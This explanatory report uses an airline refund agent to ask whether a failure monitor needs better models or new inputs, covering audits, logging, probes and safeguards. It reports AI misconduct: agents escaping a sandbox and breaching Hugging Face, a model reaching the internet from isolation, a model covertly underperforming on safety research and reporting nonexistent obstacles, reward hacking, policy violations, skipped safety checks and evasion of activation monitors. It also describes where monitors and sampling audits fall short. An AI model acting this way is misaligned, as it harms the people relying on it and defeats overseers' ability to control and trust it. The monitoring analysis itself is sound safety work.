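Suppose the airline's monitor has an AUROC of 0.58 and the team can make only one improvement. It could train a better model on the same log or start recording something new. A better model reduces only learning error, and the team can't tell from the score alone how much of the error that is. Several tests can help the team decide, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold.

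### Adding data until the curve flattens

The cheapest test is to train the monitor on larger and larger parts of the existing data and measure its error on other runs each time. For a monitor that counts failures among long-context and short-context runs, the average results would be:

| Labelled runs | Squared error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0767 |
| 1,000 | 0.0750 |
| 10,000 | 0.0748 |
| Unlimited | 0.0748 |

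With 100 runs, the monitor's error is higher than 0.0756, the error from predicting the base rate for every run. By 10,000 runs the curve is flat, so more labels would not help this monitor.

A flat curve shows that the inputs lack information only if the model can use all the information they contain. Suppose refunds went wrong exactly when the ticket and the customer's card were in different currencies, and the log recorded each currency as dollars or euros. If all four combinations were equally common, a model that added up a separate weight for each field would stay at an AUROC of 0.50 however many runs it was trained on, while a model that could use the combination of the two fields would reach 1.

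It is therefore better to try several very different models. If all their curves flatten at the same level, the inputs are the more likely cause. But all the models may instead have had too few examples, as perhaps happened in the Fragile Families Challenge. A curve can also flatten for a while and then improve again once there are enough examples of rare combinations.

### The completeness ratio

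Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed comparing a model with the best possible use of the same inputs. They define completeness as

(error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − lowest possible error)

A model scores 0% if it does no better than the naive rule and 100% if it predicts as well as the inputs allow.

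Table lookup can estimate the lowest possible error. For each distinct combination of input values, it predicts the average outcome of the training cases with that combination. Ten-fold cross-validation measures its error by splitting the data into ten parts, building the table from nine, testing it on the tenth, and repeating until every part has served as the test.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to models of human behaviour. Cumulative Prospect Theory, which predicts how people value gambles, was 95% complete even though its squared error of 67.38 looks large. The best model they tested for how people make up random sequences was only 24% complete. Without new inputs, researchers could therefore improve the second model a great deal but the first only slightly.

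For the airline, suppose the log records context length and slow replies, and the naive rule gives every run the base rate:

| Monitor | Variance explained | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Uses context length only | 1.1% | 12% |
| Makes the best use of both | 9% | 100% |

The team could improve the first monitor eightfold with the log it already has. The second monitor also explains little of the variance, but no model could do better with these two inputs. Its completeness of 100% does not measure how much a new input would add. In this example, recording the tool's version would raise the variance explained to 27%.

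Table lookup works only if most combinations of inputs occur many times in the data. Twenty yes-or-no fields allow more than a million combinations, and in a log with free text almost every run is unique. For such data, Fudenberg and colleagues suggest methods that assume similar inputs lead to similar outcomes, but then the estimate depends on what counts as similar.

A team might use its strongest machine-learning model in place of the table. If that model falls short of the best possible, every other model will look more complete than it is. For example, if the strongest model explained only 3% of the variance, the monitor that uses context length alone would appear 37% complete instead of 12%.

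Fudenberg and colleagues show that completeness also changes with the mix of cases. A completeness figure from a benchmark full of difficult refunds may not apply to the cases in an ordinary week.

### Starting copies from one saved state

A team can separate causes already in place from later randomness by saving the state of a run at some point, starting copies from it and seeing how often they end the same way.

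Two copies of each run are enough. If runs continued from a certain state fail with probability p, both copies fail with probability p². The average of p² over many states, minus the square of the base rate, is the variance of the risk between states. The share of the variance in outcomes that the saved state explains is therefore

(share of pairs in which both copies fail − base rate²) / (base rate × (1 − base rate))

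Suppose the airline starts its copies just after the fare tool replies. If it gives both copies the saved reply, they have the same version of the tool, although nobody at the airline knows which. If each copy calls the tool again, the two may get different versions. Assuming that nothing else about the state affects the risk, the results would be:

| What happens to the tool's reply | Pairs in which both fail | Variance explained |
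|---|---|---|
| Each copy calls the tool again | 0.76% | 1.1% |
| Both copies get the saved reply | 2.71% | 27% |

In 1,000 pairs, that is about 27 double failures with the saved reply and 8 without it. The airline would learn that something about the reply matters a great deal before anyone had thought of a new version. The test would narrow the search to one tool, though it would not identify the cause.

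Copies must not issue real refunds, so their tools have to be simulated or replaced with recorded replies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes one way to do this for coding agents. Another language model simulates the tools, using a snapshot of the code and the original run's tool calls and replies. Researchers can then rerun an agent from the same point even if it makes calls that the original run did not.

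The simulation can leave out the cause the team is looking for. A simulator that had seen only the old fare tool would include taxes in every price, so the copies would all look safer than real runs. The agent may also notice inconsistencies in the replies, suspect a test, and act differently. In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reason about how a test will judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

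### Asking whether experts know more

People who deal with refunds may know things that the monitor doesn't measure. Alur and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). The team finds pairs of runs with the same measured inputs and asks an expert to rate the risk of each run before anyone knows the outcome. If the expert has no relevant knowledge beyond those inputs, her ratings should be about as accurate after the team swaps them within pairs. The team repeats the swapping at random many times and checks whether the original ratings are more accurate than nearly all the swapped sets.

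For example, a supervisor might rate each run as safe or risky. A swap affects her accuracy only in pairs where one run failed, the other succeeded and her ratings differ. Suppose there are 20 such pairs, and she rated the failed run as risky in 16 of them. If she had no extra knowledge, she would do at least this well only 0.6% of the time, so she probably knows something that isn't in the monitor's inputs.

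An expert can pass this test and still be less accurate than the monitor. Alur and colleagues found signs that emergency doctors, when deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, used information that a standard risk score lacked. Even so, the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors.

The test needs pairs of runs that match. If one run in each pair has a slightly longer context, the expert may be responding only to that difference. Her ratings must also not affect the outcome, as they would if staff took extra care over every run she called risky.

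A positive result doesn't show what the expert knows. She may have read a note in the log that the engineers left out of the features, in which case the airline doesn't need to record anything new. The inputs may still be incomplete after a negative result, because the monitor and the expert may both lack information about the same cause. For example, no supervisor could tell the fare tool's versions apart if the company that runs it never announced the change.

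### Testing what a log can reveal

Another approach is to plant a known fault, remove parts of the log and see which questions a reader can still answer. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) did this with simulated workflows in which an agent must update a ticket, document or order. In the faulty runs, one component chose a valid reference to the wrong record. The later steps worked properly on that record, and only a final check showed that the wrong record had changed.

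The benchmark has 96 runs without a fault and 216 with one. The faulty runs form 108 pairs, and the two runs in a pair differ only in which component introduced the bad reference. Five language models had to decide whether each run contained a fault and, if so, name the step where it began.

With the full log, the models named the right step in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. They all had the same log, so the range comes from differences between the models. Zhu and Pu then reduced the log to basic metadata, or to the general fields of OpenTelemetry or OpenInference, two standards for recording what software does. The models still detected failures almost perfectly, with F1 scores of at least 99.5%, but named the right step in at most 0.5% of cases.

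The reduced logs still contained the final status of the run, which probably explains most of the high detection scores. A monitor that must warn of a failure before the run ends doesn't have this field. The detection scores are therefore little evidence of how useful such logs would be for prediction.

The step where the fault began matters more, because it is the earliest point at which a monitor could react. When Zhu and Pu removed only the record of which reference the agent had chosen, all five models scored zero on naming this step. Without that record, the two runs in each pair look identical, so any one answer can be right for at most one of them, and no model could average more than 50%. This limit comes from the log, but the further drop to zero could come from the log or from the models, which may have blamed a later step where the damage became visible.

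The models were also poor at judging whether the log contained enough information to identify the origin. Zhu and Pu gave them cases in which two different origins fitted the same log exactly, so the correct response was to give no answer. Adding instructions to check the evidence reduced unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three of the models, but the other two still named an origin every time.

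These results concern one family of planted faults. A fault that immediately produces an error message would be easier to locate, and companies can add their own fields to both logging standards. The method also covers only faults that someone thought to plant. But the airline could easily use matched pairs too, by looking for failed and successful runs with exactly the same log.

### Incidents that no measurement showed

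*Evaluation Blindness* examines real incidents instead of planted ones. It calls a failure silent if every measurement in place looked the same as it would in a healthy system. By this definition, about 19 of 36 incidents with verifiable public records (53%) were silent.

The paper also distinguishes two reasons for silence, which correspond to the airline team's two options. Blindness is "incidental" if the available signals would have revealed the failure but nobody had set up the measurement, and "structural" if no use of those signals could have revealed it.

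Air Canada's chatbot seems to be an incidental case. It told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow, and nothing in the system checked its claims against that policy. The paper's structural example is a bug in TRL, a library for training language models. The usual measure of training progress improved as normal while the calculation was wrong, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with another developer's specification.

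Most of the incidents in three of the paper's six classes were incidental, which suggests that many operators could detect more with what they already have. However, the sample has only 36 incidents, so sampling error alone would allow a true share anywhere from 37% to 68%. The cases also come from sources such as court documents and regulatory filings. Failures that nobody noticed can't appear there, and companies rarely publicise those they caught immediately, so the sample may misstate the share in either direction. The paper, by a single independent researcher, gives the share as 50% in one place and as 52% when it adds composite cases, which are not real incidents.

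### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

All these tests start from failures that somebody has already recognised. A team may also want to know how likely the next run is to fail in a way the team has never seen. The Good–Turing method, from 1953, estimates this chance by dividing the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of runs checked. If reviewers check 1,000 runs and find 12 such types, the estimated chance is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

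To see why, let pᵢ be the chance that a run shows failure type i, and suppose that each run shows at most one type. The probability that type i appears exactly once in n runs is n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is also the probability that run n shows a type that did not appear in the previous n − 1 runs, because (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that type i appeared in none of them. The number of types seen once, divided by n, is therefore a good estimate of the chance of seeing a new type.

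At 1.2% per run, the chance of at least one new type of failure in the next 100 runs is about 70%. The estimate depends on how finely reviewers divide failures into types. If they treated all 12 as variants of "wrong refund", the estimate would drop to zero even though the agent had not changed.

A developer who recalculates the estimate after every run and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough will tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solved this problem with a method whose guarantee holds no matter when the developer stops.

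Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the chance of a new failure type is still at least 1%. Each run without a new type multiplies her money by 1 + 0.01λ, and each run with one multiplies it by 1 − 0.99λ, where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. The chance of a new type can only fall as testing goes on, so if it is at least 1% now, it was at least 1% in every earlier run. Her money then does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach $20, the developer can reject the claim with 95% confidence and stop testing.

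With λ = 1 and no new failures, this takes 302 runs. The actual method takes longer because it splits the money among bets of many sizes and starts new bets as testing continues, so that early failures don't count against the system forever.

Li and colleagues tried the method on SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents. The method's upper limits on the chance of a new failure were tighter than those from a Good–Turing method corrected for repeated checks, and also than those from an uncorrected version, which is valid only if the developer fixes the number of runs in advance.

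The guarantee assumes that test runs are independent and come from the same mix of tasks as real use. An extension allows for known differences in the mix, but in practice some differences may be unknown. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that existing tests had missed, and that the company paused access. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures inevitably appear only in real use, and looks for them in how users respond.

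Li and colleagues state that their method also requires reviewers to be able to recognise a failure from the output. Reviewers would count a wrong refund that looks plausible as a success, so the estimated chance of a new failure excludes it. The estimate also does not account for severity. A chance below 1% may be acceptable for slightly wrong refunds but not for deleting the booking database.

### Checking a random sample

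Alerts show which incidents a monitor caught, but not how many it missed. To estimate the misses, the airline has to check some of the runs that raised no alert. Suppose staff check a random 5,000 of 100,000 such runs and find 3 wrong refunds. Each run in the sample represents 20, so the monitor missed about 60 wrong refunds. If its alerts caught another 90, it caught 90 of about 150, a recall of about 60%.

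This estimate is rough because the sample contained only three wrong refunds. The predictor could plausibly have missed between 12 and 175 wrong refunds, which gives a recall of 34% to 88%. Finding none in the sample would not be very reassuring either, since a 5% sample would contain none of the 60 wrong refunds nearly 5% of the time.

A random sample is especially likely to miss an incident that affects only a few runs:

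| Runs affected | Chance that a 5% sample includes one | Chance that a 0.2% sample includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 40% | 2% |
| 60 | 95% | 11% |
| 1,500 | almost 100% | 95% |

AI companies have used both of these rates. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Anthropic checked part of its internal traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, and that part included incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests.

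OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system that uses the 5% rate. Probes on the model's activations screen the activity of its agents, and a language model reviews whatever they flag. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of what the probes let through. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company does this because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misbehaviour. Activity from training runs of the most advanced models and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes straight to the reviewer.

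The random 5% can show which incidents the probes miss, but not which ones the reviewer misses. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't estimate how many incidents either one misses.

An automated reviewer's false alarms can also make an audit misleading. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of the correct refunds in the airline's sample, it would report 53 incidents instead of 3, and the airline would estimate that its monitor had missed 1,060 wrong refunds instead of 60. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models caught about 98% of cases of reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. People therefore have to check the flagged refunds before the airline multiplies the count by 20.

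Reading logs on this scale is expensive even with AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent about $400,000 on AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. Doubts remained about how far to trust the AI's reading.

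### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Multiplying by 20 corrects for the size of the sample, but not for incidents that the reviewer can't recognise. Suppose another 60 of the airline's unflagged runs refunded customers too little because the fare left out taxes. A 5% sample would include about three of them, but a reviewer with the same log as the monitor would see a plausible fare and a matching refund. The estimate would remain at 60 missed incidents when the true number was 120. Checking every run or adding a second reviewer with the same log would not help, and agreement between the reviewers would only make the estimate look more reliable.

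A case at OpenAI shows how this can happen when the record includes an agent's written reasoning. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the company's account of a model that, during safety research, added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles. In most of these sessions, the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

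Researchers noticed the problem in their own work and then tested for it by giving the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities work. The model completed about 10% of the hidden requirements under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. The comparison revealed a pattern that the monitors had missed in individual transcripts. It doesn't show why the model behaved this way, and one of the researchers said there was no evidence that the behavior was strategic.

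An audit can find more if the reviewer has a source of information that the monitor lacks. The airline could check refunds against an official table of taxes. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI compares an agent's transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation for sensitive work. But this comparison comes after the reviewer has flagged something suspicious, so a transcript that looks harmless may not be checked against the network logs.

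### Replaying an earlier incident

OpenAI also tested its monitors on the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. In this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company's view that its staff would have had time to intervene.

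The replay is useful because it tests the monitors on real behaviour and measures lead time. It suggests that the agents' records contained enough information for an early warning. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors for such behaviour were not running on the tests where the incident began. The main problem was therefore that nobody was using the information, not that it was missing.

The replay is much weaker evidence about future incidents. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after this incident, so the people who designed the changes already knew what had gone wrong. Testing a predictor on a case that shaped its design is like testing it on its own training data. Agents in a recording also can't change their behaviour in response to the monitors. Diario TI reports that no one has published an independent check of the replay.

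A later incident is a better test because OpenAI did not know about it in advance. In September 2026, a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But one detected incident doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many others the monitors missed during the same period.

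### What turned up in old records

After the Hugging Face case became public, AI developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* names Anthropic and Meta among the companies that made similar admissions. The evidence was already in old records, but nobody found it until they had a reason to search them. OpenAI said that early signs of its agents' misbehaviour "could have triggered an earlier response."

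For incidents like these, the companies' records contained information that their monitors and staff had not used. A team that has just learned about a new kind of failure can therefore search its old logs for earlier cases with the same pattern. A better monitor might have caught each of these cases with the existing inputs.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the failure may never have happened before or, like the missing taxes, may have left no trace in the log.

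## Adding the missing information, and what to do without it

If old logs contain no information about a failure's cause, the airline has to record something new or accept that its monitor will miss such failures. The easiest facts to add are those that somebody already knows.

### Recording changes and sources

Pan and colleagues want operators to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever the change affects, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer hold. A monitor can also use this record. If every run's log includes the version of each component, the monitor can distinguish runs from before and after a change.

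A new version number carries no information about risk until some runs with that version have known outcomes, but a small number of runs is enough. If staff checked the first 20 refunds made with the new fare tool, they would find at least five wrong ones 99% of the time. With the old version, they would find that many less than 0.2% of the time.

Recording the source of each piece of data also helps. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who then follows it. No single component appears to have failed. If the log stored the procedure's date and version with its text, a monitor could tell this run from a correct one. The airline could store each fare with the tool's name and version, and whether the price includes taxes.

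### Test calls with known answers

Suppliers don't always announce changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 language-model services from 10 providers over more than four months. The checks requested single tokens and recorded the probabilities the model assigned, which should stay about the same unless the model changes. One test used 28 input and 20 output tokens, compared with about 210,000 and 9,900 for an older method. The researchers concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. Two providers they contacted would not share details of suspected changes, though one, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

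*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this kind of check as a statistical test that has to balance false alarms, missed changes and the cost of queries. Repeated tests can produce many false alarms, so the researchers who ran the hourly checks reported a change only when the test statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average. Even a real change may be harmless, so the airline would do better to test for the error it cares about.

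Before each run, its software could ask the fare tool to price a ticket whose taxes the airline already knows. A price without taxes reveals the new version. This works only if the tool uses the same version for the test and for the customer's fare. Suppose that the supplier now assigns versions by session, so it does, and that the new version still answers one test in five from a store of old prices. The test then reveals 80% of the affected runs and never flags an unaffected one. Out of 10,000 runs, this gives:

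| | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test reveals the new version | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| Test passes, long context | 1,840 | 200 | 10.9% |
| Test passes, short context | 7,360 | 224 | 3.0% |

The best monitor ranks the runs in this order. Each of the 400 failures in the first row outranks the 8,776 successes in the other two rows and ties with the 400 successes in its own, which count as half. That makes 8,976 successes per failure. The same count for the other rows gives

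AUROC = (400 × 8,976 + 200 × 7,956 + 224 × 3,568) / (824 × 9,176) = 0.79

Without the test, the best AUROC was 0.58, and with full knowledge of the version it would be 0.84. The test also gives an earlier warning, because the software can make the test call before the agent's first step, while a version number in the fare tool's reply arrives only at step four.

### What a new measurement is worth

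To work out how much to pay for the test, the airline can compare the cost of its best decisions with and without the new input. A higher AUROC isn't enough to set that amount. Suppose a wrong refund costs $60, a review costs $5 and a review always catches the mistake. The airline should then review every run with a risk above 5/60, or 8.3%.

The table shows the average cost per run of reviews and wrong refunds, excluding measurement costs. It assumes that slow replies and test results are independent among runs with the same tool version.

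| What the monitor uses | Best AUROC | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | $4.94 |
| Context length | 0.58 | $4.26 |
| Context length and slow replies | 0.75 | $2.94 |
| Context length and test call | 0.79 | $2.66 |
| Context length, slow replies and test call | 0.82 | $2.62 |
| Context length and tool version | 0.84 | $2.26 |

If the airline uses only context length today, the test is worth up to $1.60 per run. Knowing the version with certainty would be worth $2.00, so the airline could reject a $3 measurement of it without trying it.

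The test is also worth less if the airline already monitors reply times, which are in the log. It then saves only $0.32 per run. Monitoring for slow replies recovers just 31% of the lost predictive power but two-thirds of the money, because reviews are cheap enough for the airline to tolerate many false alarms.

A measurement is worth nothing if it can't change a decision. If a review cost $40, the airline would not review even a run with a 50% risk, because the expected loss is only $30. If a review cost $1, the airline would review every run with or without the test. The AUROC would still rise from 0.58 to 0.79 in both cases.

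In practice, nobody knows in advance that a test will reveal 80% of affected runs, so the airline could try the test on a limited number of runs, check all their outcomes and repeat the calculation with the observed rates. Restarting copies from a saved state can also show whether the fare tool's reply matters enough to justify a trial.

### What activations can add

A company that runs its own model can also record activations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes using them just before each tool call to estimate whether the call is necessary and how risky it is. Software would then allow the call, block it or send it for review. Whether this works depends partly on the model.

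*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tested how well probes could predict a model's error on each token. Much of the probes' signal was the model's confidence, which is already visible in its output probabilities. Controlling for confidence removed an average of 60% of the signal across 14 models.

The signal that remained after controlling for confidence varied greatly, even within Pythia, a family of models trained in nearly the same way. The correlation between the probe's score and the error was between 0.21 and 0.38 in six of its models, but only about 0.10 in three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (parallel units that relate tokens to one another). More flexible probes didn't raise the weak models to the level of the others.

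The signal can also weaken during training. Early on, the correlation was about 0.30 in Pythia models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. By the end it was 0.25 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one, although the larger one had become better at predicting text. How a company trains its model also affects the correlation. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads, but their correlations were 0.31 and 0.09.

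A team therefore can't assume a probe that works on one model will work on its replacement. But the evidence doesn't yet cover the most advanced systems, because the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters. The practical benefit was also small. When a probe and a confidence check each flagged 20% of tokens on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the probe caught 14.9% of all errors that the confidence check had missed. Random flagging would have caught 13.0%.

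Activations may be more useful for saving computation than for improving accuracy. Just before the tool call, the probe that Fayyazi and colleagues tested predicted unauthorised actions only about as well as a text classifier or a language model that read the agent's reasoning. But it needed only about a hundred-millionth of the computation the agent used for the step.

Activations had a clearer advantage when the researchers told agents to keep permissions out of their written reasoning. A probe then predicted false final reports with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.78 for the text classifier and 0.65 for the language model. But no probe can find a fact the agent hasn't received, such as the version of the fare tool.

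### Looking up a fact before acting

When a decisive fact is missing from the record, software can fetch it before the agent acts. Fayyazi and colleagues tested such a check by giving three open models the history of another agent's customer-service run, up to the point where that agent made a change that company policy forbade. The models repeated the violation in 40%, 15% and 6% of 99 cases. When the history also included a question about whether the change was allowed and a truthful answer that it was not, the rates fell to 0%, 0% and 1%.

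The researchers added the check themselves, so this result doesn't show that agents would ask on their own. In another test, agents could call a tool that truthfully reported whether an action was allowed, but one agent still broke the policy in 4 of its 20 runs.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) found that models looked for safety evidence much less often when doing so carried a penalty. In simulated decisions about launching a product or system, four models could inspect the evidence first or launch immediately. With no penalty, all four always inspected. With a penalty of 60 points, compared with a reward of 100 for a successful launch, o3 inspected in 18% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32%, GPT-5.5 in 33% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 72%.

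Skipping an inspection can be reasonable if it uses many points. A failed launch lost 150 points and a cancelled one lost nothing. If every undiscovered problem caused a failure, inspection would be worth 150 points times the probability of a problem. That is 15 points at 10%, too little to justify a 60-point inspection, but 105 points at 70%. Yet in Tafveez's main test, raising the stated probability from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. The models responded much more to how severe a problem would be.

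The airline shouldn't leave an important check to the agent's judgment. Its software could compare every fare with an official tax table before paying a refund. The airline would then no longer need to predict wrong fares, because it could detect them in time.

An agent can still misuse evidence after finding it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that two of the stronger web agents rarely skipped a necessary search but could act before they had fully examined the results. Like other interventions, a check can also make a successful run fail, for example if it uses an out-of-date tax table. *TwinCheck* (2026) therefore compares how many tasks a check fixes with how many it breaks.

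### Variables found by incident reviews

Staff need to know what to ask before they can use test calls and lookups, and they can learn this from an incident review. If they trace a wrong refund to missing taxes, for example, they can add a log field that records whether each fare includes taxes. Reliability engineers use a formal cycle of reporting failures, analysing them and correcting the causes. Pan and colleagues want to apply this cycle to AI.

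Like the Fragile Families interviews, a review can suggest a cause but can't show how much it matters. Suppose that 18 of 20 wrong refunds involved international flights. If 90% of all refunds do too, this is no evidence that international flights contribute to the errors. Reviewers therefore need to look at successful runs too.

When incidents are rare, adding every field that a review suggests can also add irrelevant fields that match past incidents by chance. Suppose the airline has 20 incidents and 500 irrelevant yes-or-no fields, each of which is "yes" in half of all runs. About ten of those fields will be "yes" in at least 15 of the 20 incidents by chance. A monitor that relies on them will look accurate on old incidents and fail on new ones.

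The team can reduce this risk by adding a few fields, each for a stated reason, and testing them on later incidents. Near misses and deliberately planted faults can provide more examples. A version number or a test result has an advantage over 500 general fields because the team knows why it should matter before looking at the outcomes.

### Logging costs and privacy

Recording everything is expensive and can expose customers' personal data. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend more detailed logging for high-stakes agents, such as those that check loan applications, than for agents that summarise meeting notes. They also want the log's format to include privacy rules from the start that set what the log contains, who can read it and how long the company keeps it.

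Sampling reduces the cost further. Cybersecurity teams may log only one in every 1,000 packets of network traffic. This is enough to follow a trend across a service, but it doesn't help a monitor score a run that nobody logged. Some useful inputs are small. A tool's version takes a few characters and contains no personal data, while a full conversation may contain a passport number and still not show why the refund was wrong.

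### When prevention erases the evidence

A monitor that prevents failures can make the data used to train its replacement misleading. Suppose the airline's software blocks every run in which the test reveals the new fare tool, then gets the fare from another source. Of the 800 blocked runs, 400 would have ended in a wrong refund, but the log records all 800 as successes. If engineers retrain the monitor on this log, it will associate that test result with safety and stop blocking these runs, and the 400 wrong refunds will return.

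The log must therefore show where a person or the software intervened. If a reviewer corrects a refund, the airline can record the agent's original amount and label the run as a failure. But if the software stops a run before the agent calculates an amount, nobody knows how the run would have ended.

To find out, the airline could let a random 5% of these runs continue. That would be 40 runs, with about 20 wrong refunds costing $1,200 in total. The observed failure rate would usually be within about 15 percentage points of the true 50%. When retraining the monitor, engineers would count each of these runs 20 times to represent the runs the software blocked.

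This is acceptable for small mistakes in refunds, which the airline can correct later. It would be indefensible if the agent were about to delete a database or expose medical records. In those cases, engineers can instead continue the run in a simulation or estimate its outcome from data collected before the interventions began. A simulation may leave out the real cause, and the older data can mislead if the risk has changed since then.

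### Signals that lose their meaning

A signal can also become useless when someone has a reason to improve it without improving what it measures. If the airline fined its supplier for failed tests, the supplier's engineers could correct the price of the test ticket and leave every other fare wrong. All the tests would pass, and the best AUROC would fall back to 0.58. The airline can make this harder by choosing test tickets at random from past refunds whose taxes it has verified.

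Training an AI model to avoid alerts creates the same risk. Carmichael cites work by McGuinness and colleagues showing that models can learn to evade activation monitors. Fayyazi and colleagues did not test their probe on agents trained to evade it, so it might be less accurate on them. Keeping the monitor's scores out of training removes the direct incentive to evade it, but developers may still favour versions of a model that trigger fewer alerts. Random audits are a separate check, as long as nobody uses their results as a training target too.

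### Protection that needs no forecast

Some failures will remain unpredictable because the missing input is unavailable, too expensive to collect or arrives too late. Srikumar and Nguyen discuss the objection that companies should constrain agents instead of monitoring them, and reply that constraints alone assume people can predict the failures. This is only partly right, because to limit the size of refunds, the airline has to know that large wrong refunds are harmful, but it doesn't have to predict which run will produce one or why.

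**Narrow permissions** limit the damage any failure can do. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access like an untrusted account's. Separate software should enforce the limits so that the agent can't override them. A refund agent without permission to delete bookings can't delete one, even if a bad prompt, an attack or a changed tool causes it to try.

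**Staged release** limits how many people a bad change can affect. Suppose a change makes half of all refunds wrong and complaints take four weeks to arrive. At 10,000 refunds a week, a full release would produce 20,000 wrong refunds in that time, but a release to 1% of runs would produce 200. The supplier's trial of its new fare tool was a staged release, and it limited the damage to a tenth of runs. Because the supplier didn't mark which runs were in the trial, the airline couldn't compare the two versions.

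**Reversible actions** give people time to correct a mistake. The airline could show customers a breakdown of the refund and wait two days before paying it. An engineer could keep a backup that the agent can't reach, so that a deleted database can be recovered.

**Spare capacity** helps only if the backup doesn't fail for the same reason as the main system. If two systems are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, they are both down at once 0.01% of the time. If half of each system's downtime comes from a shared cause, they are both down at once about 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often. Pan and colleagues warn that agents based on the same model often fail together. A second refund agent that uses the same fare tool would repeat the first one's mistake.

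**Fast recovery** can reduce downtime as much as preventing failures. A service that runs for an average of 100 hours between failures and takes two hours to repair is down 2/102, or 2.0%, of the time. Doubling the time between failures or halving the repair time would cut this to 1/101, or 1.0%. Engineers can practise restoring a service even if they cannot predict when it will fail.

Knowing the ceiling helps the airline choose between these measures and a better predictor. With context length alone, even the largest model can reduce the cost of refunds only from $4.94 to $4.26 per run. Suppose waiting two days before payment halves the average cost of a wrong refund to $30, because many customers report mistakes in time. The cost of refunds then falls to $2.47 per run without a monitor. The airline should therefore prefer the delay to the monitor if the delay costs less than the difference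 of $1.79 per run.

The delay would also make prediction less valuable. A long-context run has a 14% risk, so its expected loss would be $4.20, and a $5 review would no longer be worth its cost. Knowing the tool's version would still save $1.00 per run, half as much as before. The airline should then stop trying to improve the context-length monitor and pay to learn the version only if that costs less than $1.00 per run.

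The balance is different for irreversible harm. If an agent sends a customer's passport number to a stranger, a backup or quick restart cannot undo the disclosure. If no available input gives adequate warning of such an action, the airline should remove the agent's permission to take it or require an independent check every time.
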